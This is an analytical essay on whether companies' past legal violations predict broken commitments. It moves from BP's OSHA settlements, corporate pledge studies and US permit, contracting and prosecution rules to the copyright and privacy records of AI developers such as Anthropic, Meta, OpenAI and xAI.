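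### The second agreement

BP's next promise to OSHA is another test of whether one broken promise predicts another. In August 2010, while still denying that it had breached the first settlement, the company agreed to pay the full $50.6 million penalty for the unfinished items and to complete them. The new terms were much stricter than those of the first settlement.

| | 2005 agreement | 2010 agreement |
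|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Audited the refinery and recommended repairs; final report due two years after BP hired them | Checked samples of BP's work and reported to OSHA every quarter |
| Money for the work | No fixed amount | $500 million set aside, and more if needed |
| Refinery manager's pay | No link to repair deadlines | Deadlines given significant weight in pay and bonus |
| Result | 241 items outstanding, according to OSHA | All 241 corrected by July 2012, according to OSHA |

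OSHA verified that BP had corrected every item, although its earlier breach alone would have suggested that it would fail again. BP also settled 409 of the 439 newer violations for $13 million. Its corrections are consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that plants under close inspection are more likely to follow through on their pledges. But the Gulf disaster had also given BP a powerful reason to avoid another public failure, and from one case we cannot separate the effect of that reason from the effects of the money, the monitoring and the bonuses.

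The second promise was also easier to keep in that OSHA had given BP until February 2012 just to submit a final schedule for some of the new shutdown systems and for correcting faults in pressure-relief equipment. Missing a date on that schedule could bring a new citation but would not count as a failure to make the repairs promised in 2005. Some of the permanent equipment may therefore not yet have been installed when OSHA declared the old items corrected.

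## Company pledges and violations across fields of law

Most corporate pledges are vaguer than BP's promise to OSHA, which was specific enough for inspectors to count the repairs left undone. On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 of them pledged to serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They promised to invest in their employees, deal fairly with suppliers and protect the environment, but set no targets or deadlines. According to Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), almost none of the chief executives asked their boards for approval before signing.

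Signing was voluntary and most companies did not sign, so researchers could ask whether signatories treated workers and the environment better than other companies did. Two teams studied this and reached opposite conclusions.

### Violations before and after signing

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked up the signatories in Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 US federal agencies. They had usable data for 141 listed companies that signed at the start, and compared these with 3,961 listed companies that did not sign. Because the signatories were unusually large, the researchers gave more weight to similar non-signatories, until the two groups matched in the average and spread of their market value, profitability, debt, plant and equipment, and foreign sales.

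The table shows how much more likely a signatory was than its weighted peers to receive at least one penalty in the year before the statement and the year after it. The 2020 figures combine the 2018 gap with the estimated change.

| Type of violation | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 21.2 points | 17.7 points |
| Labour or workplace safety | 14.3 points | 11.6 points |
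| Environmental | 10.8 points | 12.7 points |

Averaged over the two years, about 54% of companies in the weighted sample had a violation in a given year. The rate was roughly 64% for signatories and 45% for their peers, so a signature was not a sign of a cleaner legal record.

None of the changes between 2018 and 2020 was statistically significant, and comparing 2017–18 with 2020–21 gave the same result. Raghunandan and Rajgopal conclude that the statement was not a credible commitment to improve. But the data are too imprecise to rule out some improvement. The margin of error on the change in the overall gap is about 12 points either way, so the gap could have narrowed by as much as 16 points or widened by as much as nine. The pandemic also disrupted business in 2020, though it affected the peers too.

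It is less clear that signatories were more careless. A company counts as a violator if it receives a single penalty anywhere, so the measure depends heavily on how many sites it operates. Suppose every site is equally well run and has a 2% chance of a penalty each year. A company with 30 sites then has a 45% chance of at least one penalty, and a company with 50 sites has a 64% chance. Those are about the rates for peers and signatories, respectively.

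Companies matched on market value can still have different numbers of sites. The researchers got similar results when they measured size by total assets or number of employees, and when they adjusted for narrower industry groups, so a difference in the number of sites is a less likely explanation. But the signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue, mostly from their own operations, so they may have run more heavy industrial plants than their peers.

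The difference also disappears for two kinds of more serious case. Signatories were no more likely than their peers to pay a major settlement over wages or discrimination, or to face a securities settlement or a sanction from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These cases are rarer, so a real difference would be harder to detect, but if signatories were generally more willing to break the law, we would expect some sign of it here.

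### Better ratings and the exit from Russia

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that the statement did carry information. A chief executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Insincere signatories are more likely to mistreat workers, so signing is riskier for them, and sincere executives should be more willing to sign. This argument requires only that some people will notice a breach and care about it, even if no court can enforce the promise.

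To test this, they used ratings from Refinitiv, a financial-data company that scores companies on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. In 2019, signatories scored higher in most categories than other listed US companies, after adjusting for size, debt and profitability. The gap, on a 100-point scale, was about 17 points for emissions, 12.5 for treatment of workers and 7 for communities. The gap for responsibility towards customers was small and could be due to chance.

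Size accounts for much of the raw difference in workforce scores between signatories and other companies. Signatories scored 38 points higher before adjustment and about 13 points higher after adjusting for assets, debt and industry.

The signatories still had higher workforce and community scores in 2021. Their community scores had also improved more than those of other companies with similar starting scores. There was weaker evidence of improvement for workers and none for the environment.

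Dammann and Lawrence also examined which companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They treat leaving as a sign of respect for human dignity, a value the statement mentions. Signers were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave than other companies. Most US companies had little or no business in Russia, which helps explain why the difference is so small. The result held when the analysis included only companies on a Yale list of business responses to the invasion.

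The link between signing and leaving Russia did not hold reliably when the analysis also included companies that had suspended or reduced their business there. Signatories may have been more willing to leave altogether, but it is doubtful that they were more willing to respond at all. No signatory had promised in 2019 to leave a country that started a war. The decision to leave is evidence about a company's values only if leaving was costly, and the cost depended on how much business the company had in Russia.

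A signature may also reflect the person who signed more than the company. At the end of 2019, 175 companies were led by a chief executive who had signed. By the end of 2022 the number had fallen to 140, even though more companies had joined since, because many signatories had left and their successors had not signed.

### Violations and ratings measure different things

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher Refinitiv scores than their peers. The two teams disagree about whether those scores reflect how a company behaves.

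Rating agencies rely largely on what companies publish. If two manufacturers have the same injury rate and the same amount of unpaid overtime, but only one publishes a human-rights policy, a training budget and a sustainability report, that one will probably get the better rating. In earlier research, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ratings of this kind were correlated with how much a company voluntarily disclosed, but not with its compliance record or its emissions.

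A large manufacturer's size can also give it both a worse violation record and a better rating. It has more sites where inspectors can find violations, but also more staff to write reports and more investors asking for them. Both teams adjusted for size, but companies of equal size still differ in how many plants they run and how much they publish.

Dammann and Lawrence accept that the ratings are controversial. They argue that a signature that predicts a company's future rating is still useful to the investors who care about ratings. That is a fair defence of the statement as a signal, but it doesn't show that the signatories kept their word.

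Recorded violations come closer to testing whether the statement's signatories kept their promises, because an outside agency with legal powers establishes that a company underpaid its workers or polluted a river. They are still an incomplete test, because the signatories promised more than obedience to the law. A company could obey every labour law without investing in its staff. Ratings cover more of what the signatories promised, but they give credit for policies and reports as well as results. An AI developer that published a detailed frontier safety framework would do well on such a measure before it had kept any of the framework's promises.

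The best available measure is probably the change in companies' violations relative to their peers, since it compares their conduct before and after the pledge. This measure shows no sign that the pledge made a difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Underpaid workers and false accounts

The Roundtable studies provide little evidence on whether a company that breaks one law is likely to break another. Raghunandan (2021) tested this in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, using two offences that different agencies police. One was wage theft, which means denying workers pay or benefits they are legally owed, such as overtime pay. The other was financial misconduct, which meant facing an SEC accounting case or paying to settle a shareholder lawsuit over financial reports. The sample was mostly large US companies between 2004 and 2015.

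Overall, Raghunandan found no statistically significant relation between underpaying workers and financial misconduct, because the relation changed direction when a company was caught. A company was less likely to commit financial misconduct while it was underpaying workers undetected, but more likely to do so after labour inspectors caught it. He argues that underpaying workers raises profits, so a company that gets away with it has less need to falsify its accounts. Once the company is caught, he suggests, it faces closer inspection and higher penalties for a repeat offence, so it looks for another way to improve its results.

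Raghunandan and Ruchti similarly found that companies caught breaking safety rules in one state went on to commit more violations in others. In both cases, a penalty seems to have moved some of the misconduct elsewhere. A company's improved record in the field where it was caught could therefore be misleading about its overall conduct.

Wage violations could still help predict accounting fraud, even though Raghunandan found no overall relation between the two. His method compares each company with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between companies. If some companies always broke both laws and others never broke either, this method would show no relation, even though a violation of one law would perfectly predict violation of the other. His study shows when companies turn to one kind of misconduct or the other, but we need comparisons between companies to learn which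 are likely to commit both.

In most of these studies, companies that did badly in one area were more likely to do badly in another. Kedia and colleagues (2017) found that breaches of product-safety, antitrust, worker-safety and environmental law predicted later financial fraud. Altamuro and colleagues (2022) found that US drug companies that failed safety inspections were more likely to have to correct their published accounts. But Chang and colleagues (2021) found that Taiwanese companies with weak controls over their operations were no more likely to correct their accounts.

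A scandal in one field can attract investigators from another, which complicates such comparisons. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) largely avoided this problem in *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* by using executives' personal legal records, which include offences such as speeding. They found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. An accounting regulator is unlikely to open a case because an executive was caught speeding, so this is better evidence that some people are more willing than others to break many kinds of rules. However, the finding concerns individuals, and a company's labour violations may be committed by hundreds of local managers who have no contact with its chief executive.

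### Financial advisers and the firms that hire them

US financial advisers have public disciplinary records that follow them from job to job, so researchers can separate an adviser's conduct from the employer's influence. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to follow advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement or a regulator's sanction, and about a third of those had more than one incident. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

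The fivefold difference is large, but new misconduct is rare even among advisers with a record. About 0.6% of all advisers commit recorded misconduct in a given year, so the rate for those with a record is about 3%. An employer that refused to hire anyone with a record would avoid some future offenders, but it would also reject many more people who would have had no recorded misconduct that year.

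About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct on their records. A firm's bad record can therefore persist through its hiring, even after it dismisses the people responsible for earlier offences.

Misconduct was more common at firms that served the general public, and in counties with many elderly residents or low levels of education. Some firms may have tolerated misconduct because their customers were less likely to notice it. Such a firm could behave quite differently towards large investors who check its work.

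This is strong evidence that misconduct repeats within one field, but it does not show that the same advisers or firms would also break environmental or labour law, or promises that no regulator enforces.

### Specialists and generalists

Criminologists call an offender who keeps to one kind of crime a specialist and one who commits many kinds a generalist. If companies are specialists, a company's record of copyright infringement would mainly predict more copyright infringement.

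For *White Collar Crime* (1949), Edwin Sutherland collected the decisions by courts and regulators against 70 of the largest US corporations over their whole histories. He counted 980, an average of 14 each. Sixty of the corporations had decisions against them for restraint of trade, 53 for infringing patents, copyrights or trademarks, and 44 for unfair labour practices.

Most of the large corporations in Sutherland's figures committed more than one kind of offence, but we would expect this even if the offences were unrelated. Of the 70 corporations, 60 were guilty of restraint of trade and 53 of infringement, so about 45 would be guilty of both by chance alone. To show that one offence predicts the other, Sutherland would have needed to find that infringement was more common among corporations with a restraint-of-trade decision than among those without one. Only ten corporations had no such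 decision, which is too few for a useful comparison.

A shorter period makes differences between companies easier to see. In *Corporate Crime*, Clinard and Yeager (1980) counted the federal cases brought against 582 large US corporations in 1975 and 1976. About 40% of the corporations had none. Among the manufacturers with at least one case, 13% accounted for just over half of all the violations. The oil, drug and motor industries had far more than their share, which suggests that violations were concentrated partly because of the industry and the rules that applied to it.

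Companies also have different opportunities to break the law. An oil refiner can pollute a river but has few chances to infringe copyright, while the reverse is true of a software company. Each may appear to break only one kind of law because it has few chances to break others, so its record doesn't show what it would do if it had those chances.

### Good deeds as a licence for bad ones

Psychologists have proposed that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards, an effect called moral licensing. If companies behave this way, a generous pledge could be a warning of bad conduct in another field. The discussion so far has assumed that good conduct in one field is, at worst, uninformative about another.

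Some evidence suggests that good deeds can lead to later misconduct. *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) studied 49 large US companies and found that more socially responsible conduct was followed by more irresponsible conduct. The sample was small, so the result may not apply widely. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, by List and Momeni, reports an experiment on individuals. They hired more than 1,500 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer was giving to charity. Cheating was about 20% more common among those workers. The experiment shows that an employer's good deeds can affect how its staff behave, but skimping on a small online task is very different from ignoring a safety rule.

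The Business Roundtable data do not fit this explanation well. If signing had made companies feel free to misbehave, their violations should have risen relative to their peers' after 2019, but the overall gap narrowed slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The signatories had worse records before they signed, so it is more plausible that some signed because of their records. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that companies may have wanted to draw attention away from their violations, but could not test this.

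### A tendency to break rules, or a common cause

Two kinds of violation can be correlated across companies without either reflecting a company's character. In the invented example below, 500 large companies break labour law and environmental law more often than 500 small ones because they have more sites. Among companies of the same size, the two kinds of violation are unrelated, so the correlation across all 1,000 companies comes from size alone.

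| Share that also broke environmental law | Broke labour law | Did not break labour law |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Small companies | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All companies | 95 of 400 (24%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |

Across all 1,000 companies, those that broke labour law were nearly twice as likely to have broken environmental law. But once a company's size was known, its labour record did not help predict whether it had broken environmental law. The size of an AI developer is generally known, so a correlation like this would be of little use in judging one.

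Detection bias can produce the same pattern if labour and environmental inspectors both regularly visit a company in a heavily regulated industry. A link that arises this way would not help predict whether the company will keep a promise that no inspector checks.

Financial pressure is different because it could also affect a safety promise. Raghunandan found that companies were 13.7% more likely to underpay workers in years when their profits met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Wage theft also rose among companies based in regions where courts had made executives less likely to be held personally liable for it, and fell where courts had made them more likely to be. Because the study compared each company with itself over time, permanent differences in honesty between companies cannot explain these changes. A violation committed under pressure is a reason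 for concern about other promises while the pressure lasts, but much less so once it has eased.

If some people or companies have a general tendency to break rules, they should break them more often than others in the same circumstances. Egan and colleagues' study of financial advisers comes closest to showing this. It compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county and year, and so had much the same supervisors, customers and pressures. Those with a record of misconduct were more likely than the others to commit new misconduct.

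## Permits, contracts and penalties that depend on past conduct

Several US laws direct officials to consider a company's record before they grant it a permit or a contract, or decide whether to prosecute it, although there is no firm evidence that a company that breaks one law is likely to break another. Some of these rules cover breaches in more than one field of law, but the EPA's high priority violator label depends only on breaches of the Clean Air Act. The rules vary in how closely the old breach must match the new risk, and some make more sense as a way to put pressure on companies than as a way to predict what they will do.

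### Surface-mining permits

A company that applies for a permit to surface-mine coal in the United States must list its violations from the previous three years. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1997), the list covers violations of the surface-mining law of 1977 and of all federal rules on air and water pollution, but only those connected with surface coal mining. Under the law, as published on GovInfo, if any surface mine that the applicant owns or controls is currently in violation, the regulator must withhold the permit until the applicant proves that it has corrected the problem or is correcting it.

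The block therefore depends on whether a violation is still open, not on how many there have been. An operator can get a permit after correcting 40 violations in three years, but not while a single violation remains uncorrected. This makes more sense as a way to get old damage repaired than as a forecast of conduct, because an operator that wants a new permit has a reason to make the repairs. OSMRE, the federal agency that oversees surface mining, gave a similar reason for a 1988 rule on these reviews. It wanted to increase compliance by denying permits to violators and to companies related to them.

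Another part of the same provision comes closer to a prediction. The regulator must refuse a permit if it finds, after offering a hearing, that the applicant has controlled mines with a "demonstrated pattern of willful violations". According to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile, the violations must have lasted long enough, and caused enough irreparable environmental damage, to indicate that the operator does not intend to comply. They must also be violations of the surface-mining law itself, so breaking a water-pollution rule cannot support this finding, though it can delay a permit.

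### Federal contracts

US agencies may buy only from contractors they judge to be "responsible". A company has to show that it has enough money, can deliver on time, and has a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics. The integrity requirement appears both in the codified regulation, *9.104-1 General standards*, and in *FAR Overhaul*, the text agencies now use while the government rewrites its procurement rules. The requirement could still change, because the proposed rules of 18 September 2026 cover this part, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

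For larger contracts, the official must check a government database that covers five years of each bidder's performance and integrity. Under the rules, some of this information may be irrelevant, such as an expired ban or a contract for a completely different product. But if a company has recently failed on a contract, the official must presume that it is not responsible, unless the failures were beyond its control or it has corrected them. No similar presumption applies to a company that has broken an unrelated law.

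The government once told officials more explicitly to consider whether a company had complied with unrelated laws. A 1999 proposal described a company's "record of compliance with laws" as a relevant and important part of the decision, and the government adopted a similar rule in December 2000 (Federal Register, 2000). The current standard refers only in general terms to integrity and ethics, so officials must decide which breaches are relevant.

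Agencies can also debar a company, which excludes it from new federal contracts. The grounds include fraud, bribery, tax evasion and any other offence that shows a lack of business honesty and "seriously and directly affects the present responsibility" of the contractor. So a conviction for an unlisted offence counts only if the official can connect it to how the company would behave as a contractor now. This test of relevance is stricter than the database check, which seems right because debarment harms a company much more than being questioned about its past.

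### The 2014 order on labour violations

In July 2014 President Obama signed the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order, which would have given labour violations a larger role in federal contracting. Companies seeking contracts worth more than $500,000 would have had to disclose court judgments, arbitration awards and agency findings against them (Faegre Drinker, *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Order Revoked*, 2017). The requirement covered violations of 14 federal workplace laws and their state equivalents (ELInfoNet, *President Trump Revokes Blacklisting Executive Order, Including Paycheck Disclosure Requirements*, 2017), so an official buying aircraft parts would have learned of any finding that the manufacturer had underpaid its cleaners.

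Opponents called this blacklisting. They argued that companies could lose contracts over alleged violations before any final ruling, according to Faegre Drinker. White House press secretary Sean Spicer said the rule made it "too easy for trial lawyers to go after American companies" (quoted in Stanczewski, 2017, *Revoking the Fair Pay & Safe Workplaces Order*).

The objection about undecided cases is the stronger of the two, because an agency's finding can be wrong and a company may win its appeal after the contract has gone to someone else. But when MSHA counted only final decisions in identifying mines with a pattern of violations, operators had a reason to contest every citation. Officials could instead consider disputed findings and give them less weight. Spicer's complaint was about lawsuits and has no bearing on whether companies that underpay their workers make worse contractors.

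A federal court in Texas halted most of the order the day before it was due to take effect in October 2016, according to FordHarrison's *President Trump Revokes Blacklisting Executive Order, Including Paycheck Disclosure Requirements* (2017). Congress then passed a resolution cancelling the rules that implemented the order, by 49 votes to 48 in the Senate. President Trump signed the resolution on 27 March 2017 and revoked the order the same day. According to Ogletree Deakins (2017), agencies cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. Because the disclosures never began, researchers cannot use them to test whether labour violations predict how well a company carries out a contract.

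### Decisions about criminal charges

US prosecutors have changed their approach to old and unrelated misconduct several times in five years. In 2021 the Justice Department told them to evaluate "all prior misconduct" by a company and its parent, subsidiaries and affiliates, whether or not it resembled the current case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business lobby, criticised this policy. Later in 2022 the department issued the guidance that gives less weight to old cases and more to similar ones.

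That approach is now in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, which lists ten factors for judging a company's history. Prosecutors should ask whether the earlier and current cases share a root cause, even if they fall under different statutes. They should compare a company in a highly regulated industry with similar companies in that industry. They should give minimal weight to a business's conduct before its current owner bought it, if that owner has fixed the problem and brought the business into a well-designed compliance programme.

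Under a separate policy in force since March 2026, the Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crimes, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. These include repeat offending, and the new policy defines it more broadly than the May 2025 version, which applied only to the department's Criminal Division. The table is based on the department's principles and on two law firms' analyses, Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

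| Policy | Earlier misconduct of a different kind | Old misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| General principles for charging companies (current) | Counts, but less than similar misconduct | Less weight after ten years for criminal cases and five for civil or regulatory ones |
| Self-disclosure policy, May 2025 (replaced) | Not repeat offending | Not repeat offending after five years |
| Self-disclosure policy, March 2026 (current) | A criminal case counts for five years | A similar criminal case counts whatever its age |

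Suppose a chemical company settled a criminal pollution case in 2023 and reports in 2026 that its staff have paid bribes. The pollution case makes the company a repeat offender under the 2026 policy, though it would not have under the 2025 policy. If the pollution case had ended in 2016, it would not count, but a bribery case from that year would.

A repeat offender loses the Department of Justice's assurance that it won't be prosecuted, but under the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors can still decline the case. If they don't, a company that has cooperated and corrected the problem will normally get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guideline range.

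The 2026 definition covers only criminal cases. Most copyright and privacy disputes are civil, so a technology company could lose many of them without becoming a repeat offender under this policy. Prosecutors could still consider those cases under the general principles, under which a history of misconduct may be evidence of a culture that encouraged or condoned it.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

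Earlier fines have a different role in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company has already paid one for the same infringement. They must also consider fines under other EU or national laws, but only if those fines arose from the same act or omission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. These provisions are probably meant to avoid punishing a company twice for one act, rather than to impose higher fines on repeat offenders.

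For example, a company might unlawfully use medical records to build a system that screens job applicants. If a privacy regulator has already fined it, and the same use of the records also breaks the AI Act, the authority should take the earlier fine into account. A fine for copying novels to train another product would not meet that test. The authority might still consider that fine, because Article 99 also refers to "all relevant circumstances of the specific situation" (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*), but these provisions don't require it to.

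Article 101, not Article 99, governs fines on the providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission enforces it, and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 101 as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The article does not mention earlier fines, but it does mention commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. A developer's promises can therefore affect its fine, even though its record under other laws is not a listed factor.

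A regulation on how the Commission conducts these cases came into force on 10 August 2026. It covers procedure, such as access to models and the company's right to respond, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A developer that also sells finished AI systems could face fines under both articles, with a different list of factors for each.

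### Arguments for counting unrelated breaches

A rule that counts unrelated breaches against a company can deter misconduct even if those breaches predict nothing. If a company could lose its federal contracts for underpaying workers, it has more reason to pay them properly. Blundell and colleagues estimated that escalating fines greatly reduced air pollution, which suggests that such threats can work. But those fines escalated within a single law. A threat that spans several laws may be harder for managers to foresee, and it does little to deter a company that has already lost its contracts or never wanted any.

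Officials also know little about the companies they deal with. A contracting officer rarely sees how a bidder's managers make decisions, so a court judgment may be the best evidence available. That is a good reason to consider the judgment, but it is still weak evidence. In the earlier invented example with the twofold difference, excluding every company with a bad record would have prevented 20 broken promises but turned away 190 companies that would have kept theirs. Asking those companies for more information would burden them much less than excluding them, and the procurement rules require officials to ask when a bidder discloses certain offences.

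Protecting the public can justify acting on weaker evidence than punishment would require. If a contractor's failure could kill people, a modestly higher risk of failure may be reason enough to choose another. However, excluding a company protects the public only if a safer one can do the work. The procurement rules allow for this by letting the head of an agency make an exception for a "compelling reason". They also let agencies continue existing contracts with a company they have just debarred. This is hard to justify if the company is unsafe, though changing suppliers halfway through a job can also be dangerous.

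### Arguments against

A company that has paid its fine may feel that losing a contract over the same offence punishes it twice. Under the procurement rules, debarment exists to protect the government and is "not for purposes of punishment". That distinction means little to a company that loses far more from the exclusion than it paid in fines, unless it can end the exclusion by showing that it has changed. Mining operators know exactly what to do, because the permit block ends when they correct the violation. A contractor facing debarment must prove its "present responsibility", which the rules do not define. When someone asked for a definition during a recent revision, officials replied that the government had concluded in 1987 that it did not need one (Justia, 2025).

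These rules can also be unfair to large operators. An operator with 30 mines is more likely to have an open violation at one of them than an equally careful operator with a single mine, and frequent inspections find more violations. Officials can reduce this bias by adjusting for size and inspection frequency. Comparing a company with similar ones, as the Justice Department does, is a rough way to do this. The permit block also harms large operators less than a five-year count of violations would, because they can lift the block by making repairs.

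The most difficult objection to these rules is that they give companies a reason to hide their breaches. The more a recorded violation harms a company in other fields, the more the company gains by concealing it, contesting it or settling without an admission. Procurement rules add to this incentive because they count a criminal case settled out of court as a conviction only if the company admits guilt. Prosecutors weighing an earlier settlement also look at what the company admitted. A company that can choose the wording of a settlement will therefore try to admit as little as possible, and officials will learn less from it.

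Both systems try to counter this by rewarding disclosure. Prosecutors give credit to companies that report themselves, and officials considering debarment ask whether the company came forward promptly. Those officials can also debar a company for some kinds of misconduct on the balance of the evidence, without a conviction, so avoiding an admission does not always help. But the rewards work only if the company thinks investigators might find the breach anyway. And a company that reports a crime only to a regulator generally does not qualify for the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute, according to Paul, Weiss.

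## AI developers' record on copyright, privacy, labour and environmental law

US prosecutors weighing a company's history ask whether its earlier misconduct and the current case share a root cause. That is also a sensible way to approach the legal records of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (which now operates as SpaceXAI). Counting their cases would be misleading, because many depend on laws that predate large language models.

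Six questions help to judge how much a breach matters for a safety promise:

- Was the rule clear when the company acted?
- Did the people involved know they were breaking it?
- Did they hide what they did?
- Who decided, the company's leaders or someone junior?
- Did the company put it right, and did it start before anyone complained?
- Do the same people decide on safety?

Losing a dispute over an unclear law is weak evidence that a company is dishonest. The evidence is stronger if the company knowingly broke a rule and hid the breach, especially if the leaders who chose to do so also decide whether a model is safe to release. Weighing this evidence requires judgement, because there are too few AI developers to test statistically whether such conduct predicts broken safety commitments.

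### Pirated books at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors and publishers is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. A federal judge gave it final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it comes to about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books.

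The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic acquired books. In January or February 2021, as the company was starting up, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, an illegal online library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, had most of them cut up and scanned, and threw away the paper.

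Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, because the models used the text to produce something new. Nobody had alleged that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave its users infringing copies. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library.

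The dispute over training was therefore a real disagreement about unsettled law, and Anthropic won it in this court. The piracy is harder to excuse. Anthropic argued that it needed the pirated copies for training, but the judge found it had kept books even after deciding never to train on them.

He gave this account of the facts before any trial, because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without one. In the passage that Barry Sookman (2025) quotes, he accepted the plaintiffs' version of the facts about the pirated copies. A jury still had to decide the damages and whether the infringement was wilful, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). Wilfulness can greatly increase the damages, since US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, while the ordinary minimum is $750. The case settled before a jury could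 decide either question. Even so, the order cites Anthropic's own documents, and a company is unlikely to download seven million books from pirate sites by mistake.

It is less clear whether Anthropic hid the piracy. The judge criticised the company for resisting requests to show which copies it had used, and for taking back a spreadsheet on its training data after handing it over. Companies often fight over documents in court, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would conceal a failed safety test.

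In February 2024, six months before the authors sued that August, Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another way of getting books. But it kept the pirated files and agreed to destroy them only as part of the settlement.

The most serious point against Anthropic is that two of its founders, Mann and Amodei, were responsible for the piracy, and Amodei also leads the company's decisions on safety. The word "slog" suggests that the motive was to save time and trouble, rather than any objection to copyright law, and safety testing also takes time and trouble. But the founders may have thought that copying a novel did little harm and that releasing a dangerous model could do a great deal, in which case they would treat the two very differently.

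Meta also downloaded books from Library Genesis, according to documents from a lawsuit by 13 authors, but had a much better result in court. It had earlier considered paying for licences, and some employees were uneasy about the downloads. An internal memo recorded that the team had permission after an escalation to "MZ", Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and that the company would not publicly disclose its use of the collection.

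On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use. He treated the downloading as part of the training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. Chhabria stressed that he had not declared Meta's practice lawful in general, and that the authors had lost largely because they brought too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He left undecided a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

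Anthropic agreed to a record settlement and Meta won its case, but both companies knew that the books were pirated, and both chief executives were involved. Meta's record looks worse on concealment because its plan not to disclose the source was in writing.

### Personal data and an overturned fine

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had no way to check users' ages, and had not reported a March 2023 data breach to the authority. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

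The annulled fine against OpenAI should not count as a finding, though any list of penalties compiled in 2025 will still include it. Even before the court ruled, the fine was weak evidence about OpenAI's character, because European regulators' joint guidance on when a developer may rely on its "legitimate interests" to train on personal data came out only in the same month. The duty to report a data breach was much clearer. Knowingly ignoring that duty would be more relevant to safety, since developers also have to report dangerous incidents, but an annulled decision can't establish that OpenAI did so.

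xAI's chatbot Grok learned partly from posts on the social network X, which Elon Musk also controls. In 2024 X turned on a setting that allowed this by default. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court that August, and X first suspended its use of Europeans' posts from the previous few months and then agreed to make this permanent. The case ended without a ruling on whether X had broken the law. X corrected the problem quickly once a regulator went to court, but many users had learned of the setting only after it was already on. Musk ran both companies, so the same person had authority over this decision and over xAI's approach to safety.

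### Broken promises to regulators

Two of the technology companies' privacy and copyright cases resemble BP's settlement with OSHA, because the company had made a promise to a regulator.

In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, not to mislead users about how much control they had over their information. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, for example by letting app makers get information from users who had limited their posts to friends, if those friends used the apps. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty without admitting the allegations, and Zuckerberg had to personally certify the company's compliance every quarter. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken its promises again, which Meta disputed.

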